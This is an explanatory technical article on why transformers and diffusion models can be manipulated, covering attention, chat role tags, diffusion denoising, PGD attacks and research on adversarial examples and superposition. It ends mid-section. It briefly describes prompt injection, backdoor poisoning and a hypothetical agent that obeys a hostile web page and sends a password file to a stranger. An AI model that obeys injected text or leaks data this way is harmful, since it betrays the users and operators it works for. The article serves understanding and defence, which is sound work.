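# Architectural weaknesses of transformer and diffusion models under adversarial manipulation

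## How transformers and diffusion models process their inputs

A transformer is a neural network that works on a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and mixes information between the items at every stage. Nearly all large language models are transformers. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many small steps. Most well-known image and video generators are diffusion models, and the newer ones use a transformer to remove the noise, so the two families overlap.

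An attacker can design an input that makes a transformer or diffusion model produce a wrong or unwanted output, sometimes one the attacker chose in advance. The input may be a photograph with changes too faint to see, or a web page containing a sentence meant for an AI agent. Some of these failures come from bad training data, some from careless software around the model, and some from the way the model computes. Telling them apart requires a fairly exact understanding of how the model processes an input.

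### From a prompt to the next token

A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. Developers usually build that list before training by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new unit. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a translation system with a list of about 37,000 tokens. Newer lists are longer, and token numbers run past 200,000 in OpenAI's (2025) guide to the "harmony" text format of its gpt-oss models. In a worked example there that contains the question "What is 2 + 2?", "What" is 4827, "is" with the space before it is 382, the digit 2 is 17, and the question mark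 shares a token with the quotation mark that follows it.

The model first uses each token number to select a row of its embedding table. That row, a list of learned numbers, is the token's embedding. An embedding had 512 numbers in the 2017 base transformer and has thousands in large models now. The row is the same wherever the token occurs, so Vaswani and colleagues added a second list of numbers that encodes the token's position in the sequence.

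From here on, each position carries one vector, and every layer adds to it. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, using the same learned weights for all of them. Each part computes an update from the current vector $x$, and the model adds it to $x$, giving $x + \mathrm{Sublayer}(x)$, with a rescaling step to keep the numbers in range. An early contribution therefore stays in the sum unless a later update cancels it. The 2017 system had six such layers for reading the source sentence and six for writing the translation. Most language models today keep only the writing half, with many more layers.

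Attention is the part that matters most for what follows. The model multiplies each running vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the computation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

Row $i$ of $QK^{\top}$ holds the dot products of position $i$'s query with every key, which serve as scores. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing with that length: the dot product of two random vectors with $d_k$ independent components of variance one has variance $d_k$. The softmax then works row by row, as *On Dimension-Free Transformer* (2025) writes out, and turns scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ into

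$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_k}} .$$

The $a_j$ are the attention weights. They are positive and sum to one, so the output at a position is a weighted average of the values. Large models run many of these computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer. The base transformer of 2017 had eight heads per layer, with keys of length 64.

Suppose a position gives three others the scores 2, 1 and 0, which produce attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If someone inserts a fourth item that also scores 2, the weights become 0.40, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.40. Each original item loses about 40 percent of its weight, although it has not changed, because the weights must sum to one. The new item's weight cannot be exactly zero, because $e^s$ is positive for every finite score $s$. The exception is masking, in which the program sets chosen scores to minus infinity. Language models use a mask to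 stop each position from attending to later ones, but standard attention does not mask any earlier positions.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's vector by another matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax converts these scores into next-token probabilities. A sampling program draws one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, which processes the drawn token like any other input token. OpenAI's example ends with the answer "2 + 2 = 4.", which takes eight draws, plus a ninth for a special token that stops the process.

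### A chat as one sequence

Chat services display separate messages, but the model continues a single sequence. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, has a software library that converts the messages with a template, and its documentation page *Chat templates* describes the result as "still just a sequence of tokens". The template joins the messages and puts role tags between them, which are special tokens that mark text as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself.

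In OpenAI's format, the question about the sum becomes a marker that opens the message, the word "user", a marker that ends the header, the question itself, and a marker that closes the message. The input ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant", and the model continues from there. It writes its reasoning in a channel labelled "analysis" and its answer in one labelled "final". Earlier turns of the conversation, the developer's instructions and the contents of any web page the model has fetched are all part of the same sequence.

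OpenAI ranks the role tags for its gpt-oss models in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool, and the earlier role prevails in a conflict. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that a user tag should mark text as external, possibly hostile and in need of a reply. A tool tag should mark text as material to use but never obey, and the tag for the model's own reasoning should mark text as trustworthy.

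The attention formula does not encode this ranking. A role tag has an embedding like any other token, the same matrices produce queries, keys and values for trusted and untrusted text, and a tag affects the words after it only through the ordinary computation. The model learns during training what the tags mean. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which were trained from the same base model but use different markers for the same roles. If a program leaves out the tokens that open the reply, a chat model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Because the ranking is only learned, models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text from an untrusted source as if they came from someone with authority.

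### From noise to an image

A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have deliberately spoiled. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the version on which most later work builds. They took an image $x_0$, scaled its pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, and mixed it with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon .$$

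The step number $t$ runs from 1 to 1,000, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost one to almost zero. At step 500 on this schedule, the image is multiplied by about 0.28 and the noise by about 0.96, so a pixel of value 0.5 that draws a noise value of 1.0 becomes about 1.10. By step 1,000, the image's factor has fallen to roughly 0.006.

The denoiser, a network written $\epsilon_\theta$, receives the spoiled image and the step number and has to predict the noise. For the pixel just mentioned, the right answer is 1.0. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average squared error,

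$$L=\mathbb{E}_{t,x_0,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right\|^2\right],$$

over random images, random steps and random noise. Because this loss is an average over random draws, it sets no limit on the error at one particular input that somebody has searched for.

To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise at step 1,000 and works backwards:

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t-\frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\right)+\sigma_t z .$$

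Here $\alpha_t$ is the factor for a single step, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of these factors up to $t$. Each step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise $\sigma_t z$. Ho and colleagues ran the denoiser 1,000 times per image; later methods need far fewer runs. In all these methods, the output of one step is the input of the next.

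Many recent models use a straight line between image and noise, $z_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$ with $t$ between 0 and 1, and train the network to predict the direction of that line, $\epsilon-x_0$. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) showed that this objective equals noise prediction with a different weighting of the steps, so networks trained either way can be called denoisers.

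### The parts of an image generator

Running a denoiser on raw pixels is expensive. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved the whole process into a compressed version of the image, called the latent. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, reports that nearly all large image and video generators now work this way. A latent diffusion model has four parts:

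- The image encoder compresses a picture into a latent. The encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, turns a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, or 196,608 numbers, into 4,096 numbers.
- The text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings.
- The denoiser removes noise from the latent, step by step, under the guidance of those embeddings.
- The decoder expands the finished latent into pixels.

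Developers first train the image encoder and decoder together, then freeze them while training the denoiser. Rombach and colleagues trained their text encoder along with the denoiser, but most later public systems used an existing one. Stable Diffusion uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2024). According to *DiTailed* (2026), Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux combine CLIP with the language model T5, and Qwen-Image takes its embeddings from a model that handles both text and images. A single generator may therefore contain parts that different organisations trained for different purposes. The denoiser receives only the text encoder's numerical output, not the prompt itself.

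Generating an image from text alone does not use the image encoder. When a user uploads a picture for editing, the picture enters the model through the encoder, which later proved to be the vulnerable part in many attacks on image editing.

In the 2021 design the text reaches the denoiser through cross-attention, the same formula as before, with queries from the image and keys and values from the text. Most systems then strengthen the prompt's influence. At each step they compute one noise prediction with the prompt $c$ and one without it, and exaggerate the difference by a factor $s$ greater than one:

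$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+s\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\right).$$

Any change in the prediction that comes from a change in the text embeddings therefore counts $s$ times over.

The denoiser used to be a U-Net, a network built mainly from small filters that slide across the image. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (Peebles and Xie, 2022) replaced it with a transformer. This diffusion transformer cuts the 32-by-32 latent into patches (256 of them at a patch size of two), treats each patch as a token, and takes only a category label as guidance. Esser and colleagues added full prompts by joining the text and image tokens into one sequence for attention, with separate learned matrices for each kind. *TIDE* (2026) describes this as the architecture of most leading image models. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free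 High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) notes that any token, text or image, can attend to all the others. The image therefore alters the text representation at every layer, whereas under cross-attention that representation stayed fixed.

Image editors also add the user's picture to the sequence. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) presents an editor in which a frozen encoder turns the picture into tokens, and the program appends them to the tokens of the image being generated. A constant offset in the position coordinates distinguishes the two sets of tokens. The offset works roughly like a role tag in a chat, in that the network learns to use it but the attention formula does not enforce it.

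### Describing an attack

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes attacks by their goal, the attacker's access and the size of the permitted change, and a claim that an attack works means little without these details. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model produces any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce the specific output the attacker wants. Zhang and colleagues use "targeted" more narrowly, for prompts that bypass an image generator's safeguards and produce forbidden content. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how each input number affects the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, as a customer of an online service does.

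The perturbation budget limits how much an attacker may change an input. For images, it is usually a cap $\varepsilon$ on the change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) also requires the result to remain a valid input, so no pixel may become darker than black. Text has no equally natural measure because tokens are discrete, so researchers count altered characters, words or sentences instead. They usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the intended result. This rate depends on the test used to judge success.

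Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard white-box search. It changes the input a little at a time in whichever direction raises a chosen error $J$, and after every step it pulls the input back inside the budget. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which credits the method to Madry and colleagues, gives the update in essentially this form:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J(x^{(k)})\right).$$

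The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives how fast the error rises with each input number, and the sign function keeps only whether each of those rates is positive or negative. The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ projects the result back into the budget.

A two-pixel image illustrates how projected gradient descent (PGD) works. Let the pixels be (0.50, 0.20), the budget 0.03 per pixel and the step size 0.02. Let the error be $J=5x_2-3x_1+0.3$, with a wrong label whenever $J$ is above zero. Initially, $J=-0.20$ and the label is right. The gradient is (−3, 5), so its sign is (−1, +1), and the first step gives (0.48, 0.22) with $J=-0.04$. The second step would give (0.46, 0.24), but this exceeds the budget because each pixel would be 0.04 from its original value. The projection moves the image back to (0.47, 0.23), where $J=0.04$ and the label is wrong. On a real network the gradient differs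 from point to point, so the attacker recalculates it at each step and often repeats the search from several random starts. Success proves that a harmful input exists within the budget, but one may also exist when PGD fails to find it.

### When a weakness belongs to the architecture

An architectural weakness is a way to manipulate a model that results from how the model computes, so more training of the same design can reduce it but not eliminate it. A weakness is more likely to be architectural if it persists across models that were trained differently and if changing the design removes it.

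Vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and treat these as tokens, at first looked more robust to adversarial attacks than the older convolutional networks, which rely on sliding filters. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) recounts how later work overturned that claim. The early comparisons had set large, heavily pre-trained transformers against smaller convolutional networks. When Bai and colleagues matched size and training, the convolutional networks withstood PGD attacks as well as the transformers did, or better. Mahmood and colleagues found that strong PGD attacks drove the accuracy of both kinds close to zero. The weakness persists when the training changes and appears in networks with either attention or convolution, so attention cannot be its cause, and the explanation has to be sought in what the two designs share.

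The same review also includes a contrary result. Kim and colleagues disturbed the phase of an image's frequency components, which carries much of the information about where shapes lie, and vision transformers lost far more accuracy than convolutional networks did. This weakness does vary with the design, though the finding would be stronger evidence if training had been matched as closely as in Bai's comparison.

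Neither test alone can show whether a weakness comes from the architecture or from training. Models from different developers are trained by the same general method and often on similar data, so a weakness they all share may come from training. Changing the architecture nearly always means training a new model, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two.

Some faults come from the training data. In a backdoor attack, someone plants examples in that data so that a hidden trigger later forces a chosen answer. The same design trained without those examples does not have the fault. Deployment faults are in the software around the model. For example, OpenAI warns developers not to show users the analysis channel of its gpt-oss models, because it did not train that channel to the safety standard of the final answer. An app that displays it anyway can be fixed by changing only the app.

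A single incident can involve deployment, training and architecture. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page and sends a file of passwords to a stranger. The operator deployed the agent with access to the file and a way to send it. How readily the agent obeys text under a tool tag depends largely on its training. The architecture processes the page's tokens in the same attention computation as the user's request, and it would still do so if the operator removed access to the file and the developer retrained the model.

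## Why small input changes can have large effects (since 2013)

Sliding filters and attention work differently, but both rest on weighted sums of very many numbers, and networks of either kind fail under small, well-chosen changes to an image. Researchers documented the failure four years before the transformer appeared. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change $r$ that would give an image $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

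$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, and the last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. Solving this exactly is too hard when $f$ is a neural network, so they approximated the answer with a standard optimiser. For every image they tried, they found an altered copy that looked almost the same but received the wrong label, which they called an adversarial example. AlexNet, a convolutional network, labelled every photograph in one set "ostrich" after an average change of about 0.0065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

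Random noise does far less harm than changes tailored to a network. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, people could hardly read them, yet the network still classified 51 percent correctly. Tailored changes about a sixteenth of that size brought its accuracy to zero. The same changes also worked on networks they had not been made for. This effect is called transfer, and any explanation of adversarial examples has to account for it. Examples built for a digit network with 200 units per layer caused 20.3 percent errors in a separately trained one with 100 units per layer, and examples built for the smaller network caused 6.6 percent errors in the larger one. Random noise slightly larger than these changes caused no errors in either network.

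Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the space of images, which random sampling almost never hits. This description fits the noise result but makes transfer puzzling, since two separately trained networks would need to have pockets in the same places.

### Many small changes in one direction

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that small input changes can have large effects because deep networks are too linear. This was a simpler explanation than the extreme non-linearity that many people had blamed.

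Suppose a unit computes a score $w^\top x$ from 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker may change each input by at most 0.01. The worst change raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one. All the contributions then add up, and the score rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1. If each input instead changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, which is 100 times less.

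If a linear model has $n$ inputs with average absolute weight $m$, and an attacker can change each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the most damaging change is $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$. Changes of the same size with random signs typically have an effect that grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. The attacker's advantage over random noise therefore grows with the number of inputs, and a photograph has hundreds of thousands of them.

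Whether a shift of 1 in the score changes the label depends on how large ordinary scores are. If input values vary by about 0.5 around their average and are not particularly aligned with the weights, scores also vary by about 0.5, and a shift of 1 changes most labels. If every input value lined up with its weight, scores would reach 50 and the attack would hardly matter. The argument therefore holds only if inputs have many dimensions and natural images align only weakly with the weights.

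For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the error, giving the perturbation $\eta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x J$. This is the fast gradient sign method, which is effectively a single large step of PGD. On handwritten digits with a perturbation budget of 0.25, it raised the error rate to 99.9 percent for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4 percent for a deeper network, whose average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6 percent. A single step would be unlikely to work so well if the network's response were highly irregular.

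On this account, the weakness arises because engineers prefer units that respond almost linearly, which make networks easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point. It still misclassified 55.4 percent of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2 percent. However, deep RBF networks were very hard to train, so avoiding confident mistakes this way meant losing much of what makes deep networks useful.

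Training also affects how vulnerable a network is. A network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that stays constant around each training image, but ordinary training does not require it to learn one. When Goodfellow and colleagues added attacked images to the training set, the error rate on such images fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, though the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4 percent. Adding random noise to the training set made little difference (86.2 or 90.4 percent errors, depending on the noise), which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

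There is good evidence against the strict version of the linear account. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that it crossed many regions, so the network is not linear over the distance an attack covers. Lines in the gradient-sign direction also tended to cross more regions than lines in random directions. Small changes to many inputs can still add up to a large effect, because this requires only that the gradient keep roughly the same direction along the way, and PGD recalculates the gradient at every step anyway. Work on Lipschitz constants examines how steep the network's response can get.

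### Patterns that people do not see

The linear account explains how a small change adds up to a large one, but it explains little about why the sensitive directions exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes them to the data. Images contain faint patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label, and training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using them.

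They defined a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

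A non-robust feature meets the first condition and fails the second. It helps on ordinary images, and an attacker can reverse it.

In the main experiment of "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019), the researchers took an image, say of a dog, altered it slightly until a standard classifier labelled it "cat", and stored it in a new training set as a cat. To a person, almost every label in that set looks wrong. The researchers then trained a new network on the set and tested it on normal, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network reached 63.3 percent accuracy, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing.

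In that version the wrong label was random, and visible shapes can still carry a little information about it. A second version prevents this by assigning wrong labels according to a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs cats and do worse than chance. Accuracy was 43.7 percent, which is hard to explain unless the faint changes carry information that also holds for ordinary images.

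Ilyas and colleagues also built the opposite training set, keeping only the features used by an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. They concluded that the vulnerability does not come from a particular class of model. That is a strong conclusion to draw from this experiment, because selecting the features required an adversarially trained network.

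Later work has disputed what the faint patterns are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) doubts that they are generally useful, since a generally useful feature should support good representations on its own. Some attacks may not use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these attacks "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had acknowledged this possibility in 2019, citing attacks by Preetum Nakkiran that do not exploit non-robust features.

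The two accounts give different reasons why adversarial examples transfer between models. Goodfellow and colleagues expected transfer wherever networks learn similar, nearly linear functions from the same task, and they expected those networks to give the same wrong answer. They attacked a deep network that classified digits. When a linear classifier also got a digit wrong, it gave the same label as the deep network 84.6 percent of the time. For an RBF network, the figure was 54.3 percent. Averaging networks does not remove a weakness they share. An ensemble of twelve still misclassified 87.9 percent of the examples built to fool only one of them.

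Ilyas and colleagues expected attacks to transfer between networks that learn the same brittle patterns. An architecture that learns well from the mislabelled images should then also be easy to fool with attacks made on the network that produced those images. This held across five architectures. Attacks that do not transfer should also be useless as training data, and Nakkiran found that his non-transferring attacks were.

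These tests do not settle the dispute, because networks that rely on the same patterns will usually have similar gradients too. The accounts differ most in what they predict for a network that responds to its input very differently. The RBF result supports Goodfellow and colleagues' account, but that network was much weaker and may not have learned the faint patterns.

### When features share dimensions

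A third explanation is based on the view, held by many researchers, that networks represent a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", as a direction in the list of numbers that a layer produces. If property $i$ has direction $v_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the layer's output is approximately $h=\sum_i a_i v_i$. In this literature, "feature" means a property represented in this way, which is narrower than the sense in which any function of the image is a feature.

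A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. A network that represents more features than that must let some directions overlap, which is superposition. To read feature $j$, a later layer takes the dot product of $h$ with $v_j$. For directions of length one, the result is

$$v_j^\top h = a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i).$$

The first term is the right answer. The second is interference from every other active feature, weighted by its overlap with $v_j$.

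On ordinary inputs, interference is usually small because few features are active at once. Suppose feature $j$ is absent and the others each overlap with it by 0.05, some positively and some negatively. Five features active at strength 1 then typically produce a false reading of about 0.11, which the network can suppress with a threshold. An attacker might instead shift 200 features by only 0.1 each, matching the sign of each shift to the sign of the overlap. The false reading is then 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, as large as if feature $j$ were fully present.

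The arithmetic is the same as in the linear account, but it applies to features instead of pixels. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) suggested a link between adversarial vulnerability and superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The conditions for superposition are common. ResNet-18, a convolutional network, distinguishes 1,000 classes from 512 numbers, and the language model Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 tokens from 4,096 numbers.

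Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. Their toy network had to reconstruct 100 features from 20 hidden units. Such a network represents more features when each is rarely active, so they could control superposition by changing how often features appeared. They trained 30 networks at different settings and attacked them with changes to the input vector equal to 10 percent of its length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs.

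Superposition fell when the networks were trained on attacked inputs. In the example examined closely, average interference was about twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Robust networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

The evidence from real networks is less direct. Nobody can count the features in a ResNet-18, so Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that try to rebuild a layer's output from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other cause, but adversarial training changes a network in many ways and could simplify the layer's output for a different reason. They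 also counted active features in the network's last stage. Clean images activated 126 on average and PGD images 351, as would be expected if attacks push on many features at once. Single-step attacks activated only 128, so the pattern does not hold for every attack.

### Predicting the attack from the geometry

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attack itself. In their synthetic task, the input holds several pieces of numerical evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct class is the one with the largest total. The network compresses the input to $m$ numbers, $h=W_e x$, then computes a score $w_c^\top h$ for each class $c$. Because $m$ is smaller than $k$, the class directions $w_c$ have to overlap. The correct class is defined by an exact rule, so they could check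 that an attack had changed the network's answer but not the correct one.

Suppose the attacker wants to move an input from source class $s$ to target class $t$. A change $\delta$ moves the difference between the two scores by $(w_t-w_s)^\top W_e\,\delta$. Among all changes of a given length, the one with the largest effect points in the direction

$$\delta\propto W_e^\top(w_t-w_s).$$

Each piece of evidence therefore changes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with $w_t-w_s$. The attack raises or lowers evidence for classes unrelated to $s$ or $t$, which is why it looks arbitrary from outside.

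Stevinson and colleagues compared this prediction with attacks found by PGD. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions. For random directions, it was 0.00. The network is linear, so the formula is the gradient of the score difference. PGD follows gradients, which makes the close match less surprising.

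The controls provide stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example at any budget tested. Adding classes while keeping $m$ fixed steadily lowered accuracy under attack. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not alter its evidence. Compression alone was enough to make the network vulnerable, since every input number in the task is genuine evidence for its class and there are no faint, brittle patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe.

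The same set-up can also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, the dot products between directions are the same in both networks, and so is the best attack. Stevinson and colleagues tested seven classes in two dimensions, varying how strongly evidence for different classes occurred together in the data. When the evidence for each class was independent, networks from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When the classes came in linked pairs, 33 percent transferred. When the data linked all the classes in a ring, the networks converged on nearly the same arrangement and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

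This brings the earlier accounts closer together. The data determines what networks have in common, as Ilyas and colleagues held, and the attack works through a sum of small aligned contributions, as Goodfellow and colleagues described. The interference account adds a reason for a particular direction to be sensitive. Adversarial suffixes also transfer between language models, but none of these experiments involved text.

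For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers on four sets of photographs and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful PGD attack at a budget of 2/255, they measured how much the altered pixels changed each class score. They compared these changes with the prediction from the overlaps, $w_c^\top(w_t-w_s)$, leaving out the source and target classes because those would match trivially. The table gives the average correlation for different widths of the narrow layer.

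| Image set | Width 0.2 × number of classes | 0.3 × | 0.5 × | 1.0 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

In one example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. This can happen without an explicit narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

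However, the narrowest networks do not represent ordinary ones well. On CIFAR-10, reducing the width from ten to two cut accuracy on unaltered images from 89.3 percent to 58.7 percent. Unlike in the synthetic task, PGD still found successful attacks on the vision transformers when they had as many dimensions as classes, although the overlaps between classes now predicted little about those attacks. The attacks may exploit superposition in earlier layers or something else. Stevinson and colleagues therefore describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The evidence so far comes from toy networks and image classifiers, and no one has yet measured how much of the vulnerability of a language model or an image generator comes from interference.

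### Whether cleaner neurons weaken the argument

Superposition became popular because of the belief that single neurons mix unrelated concepts, a belief that several researchers challenged in late 2026. It comes partly from the first paper on adversarial examples, in which Szegedy and colleagues also reported that the images that most strongly activated a single unit had no more meaning in common than those that most strongly activated a random combination of units.

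In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the classic examples, some of which he helped to find. Counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90 percent of cases in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7 percent have two related ones. He calls superposition the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier in which the early examples turned up. Changing its architecture, but not its size or training data, made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at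 Goodfire (2026), also finds that neurons are sparsely active and that short descriptions fit them. Owen Lewis, who co-wrote the 2025 paper on superposition, is one of its co-authors.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar view at Anthropic by a different method, looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active for both a question about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. The topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the token "John", which is part of each answer. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

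These findings concern neurons, whereas the interference argument concerns directions, a distinction Chan (2024) had already drawn in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*. A neuron in a transformer's feed-forward network adds its activation times one fixed vector to the running vector at each position, as Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The vision transformers of Stevinson and colleagues have 1,536 such neurons in each of 12 layers, so 18,432 fixed vectors share a 384-dimensional space, in which at most 384 of them can be at right angles to one another. The vectors would therefore overlap even if every neuron had a single clear meaning. Linsefors (2026) takes roughly this position in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting compression in the running vector but not in the neurons.

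Cammarata claims that a network short of capacity merges related concepts into coarser ones rather than combining unrelated ones. If so, toy networks with many independent features contain more interference than real ones do. Related features would still interfere with each other, and similar classes such as cat and dog did lie close together in the vision transformers. If mixed neurons are a main cause of adversarial examples, the clean versions of InceptionV1 should resist PGD better than the original, which can be tested directly.

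*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions almost unchanged on ordinary text. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as the models grew, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Even on ordinary text, a large model therefore combines many neurons' contributions at once. An attacker can search for a harmful combination that training never produced.

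## How sharply attention responds to its inputs (since 2020)

The attacks described so far work because a network's output moves much further for some changes than for others. A Lipschitz constant puts a number on the steepest response. For a function $f$, it is the smallest $K$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le K\,\|x-y\|$$

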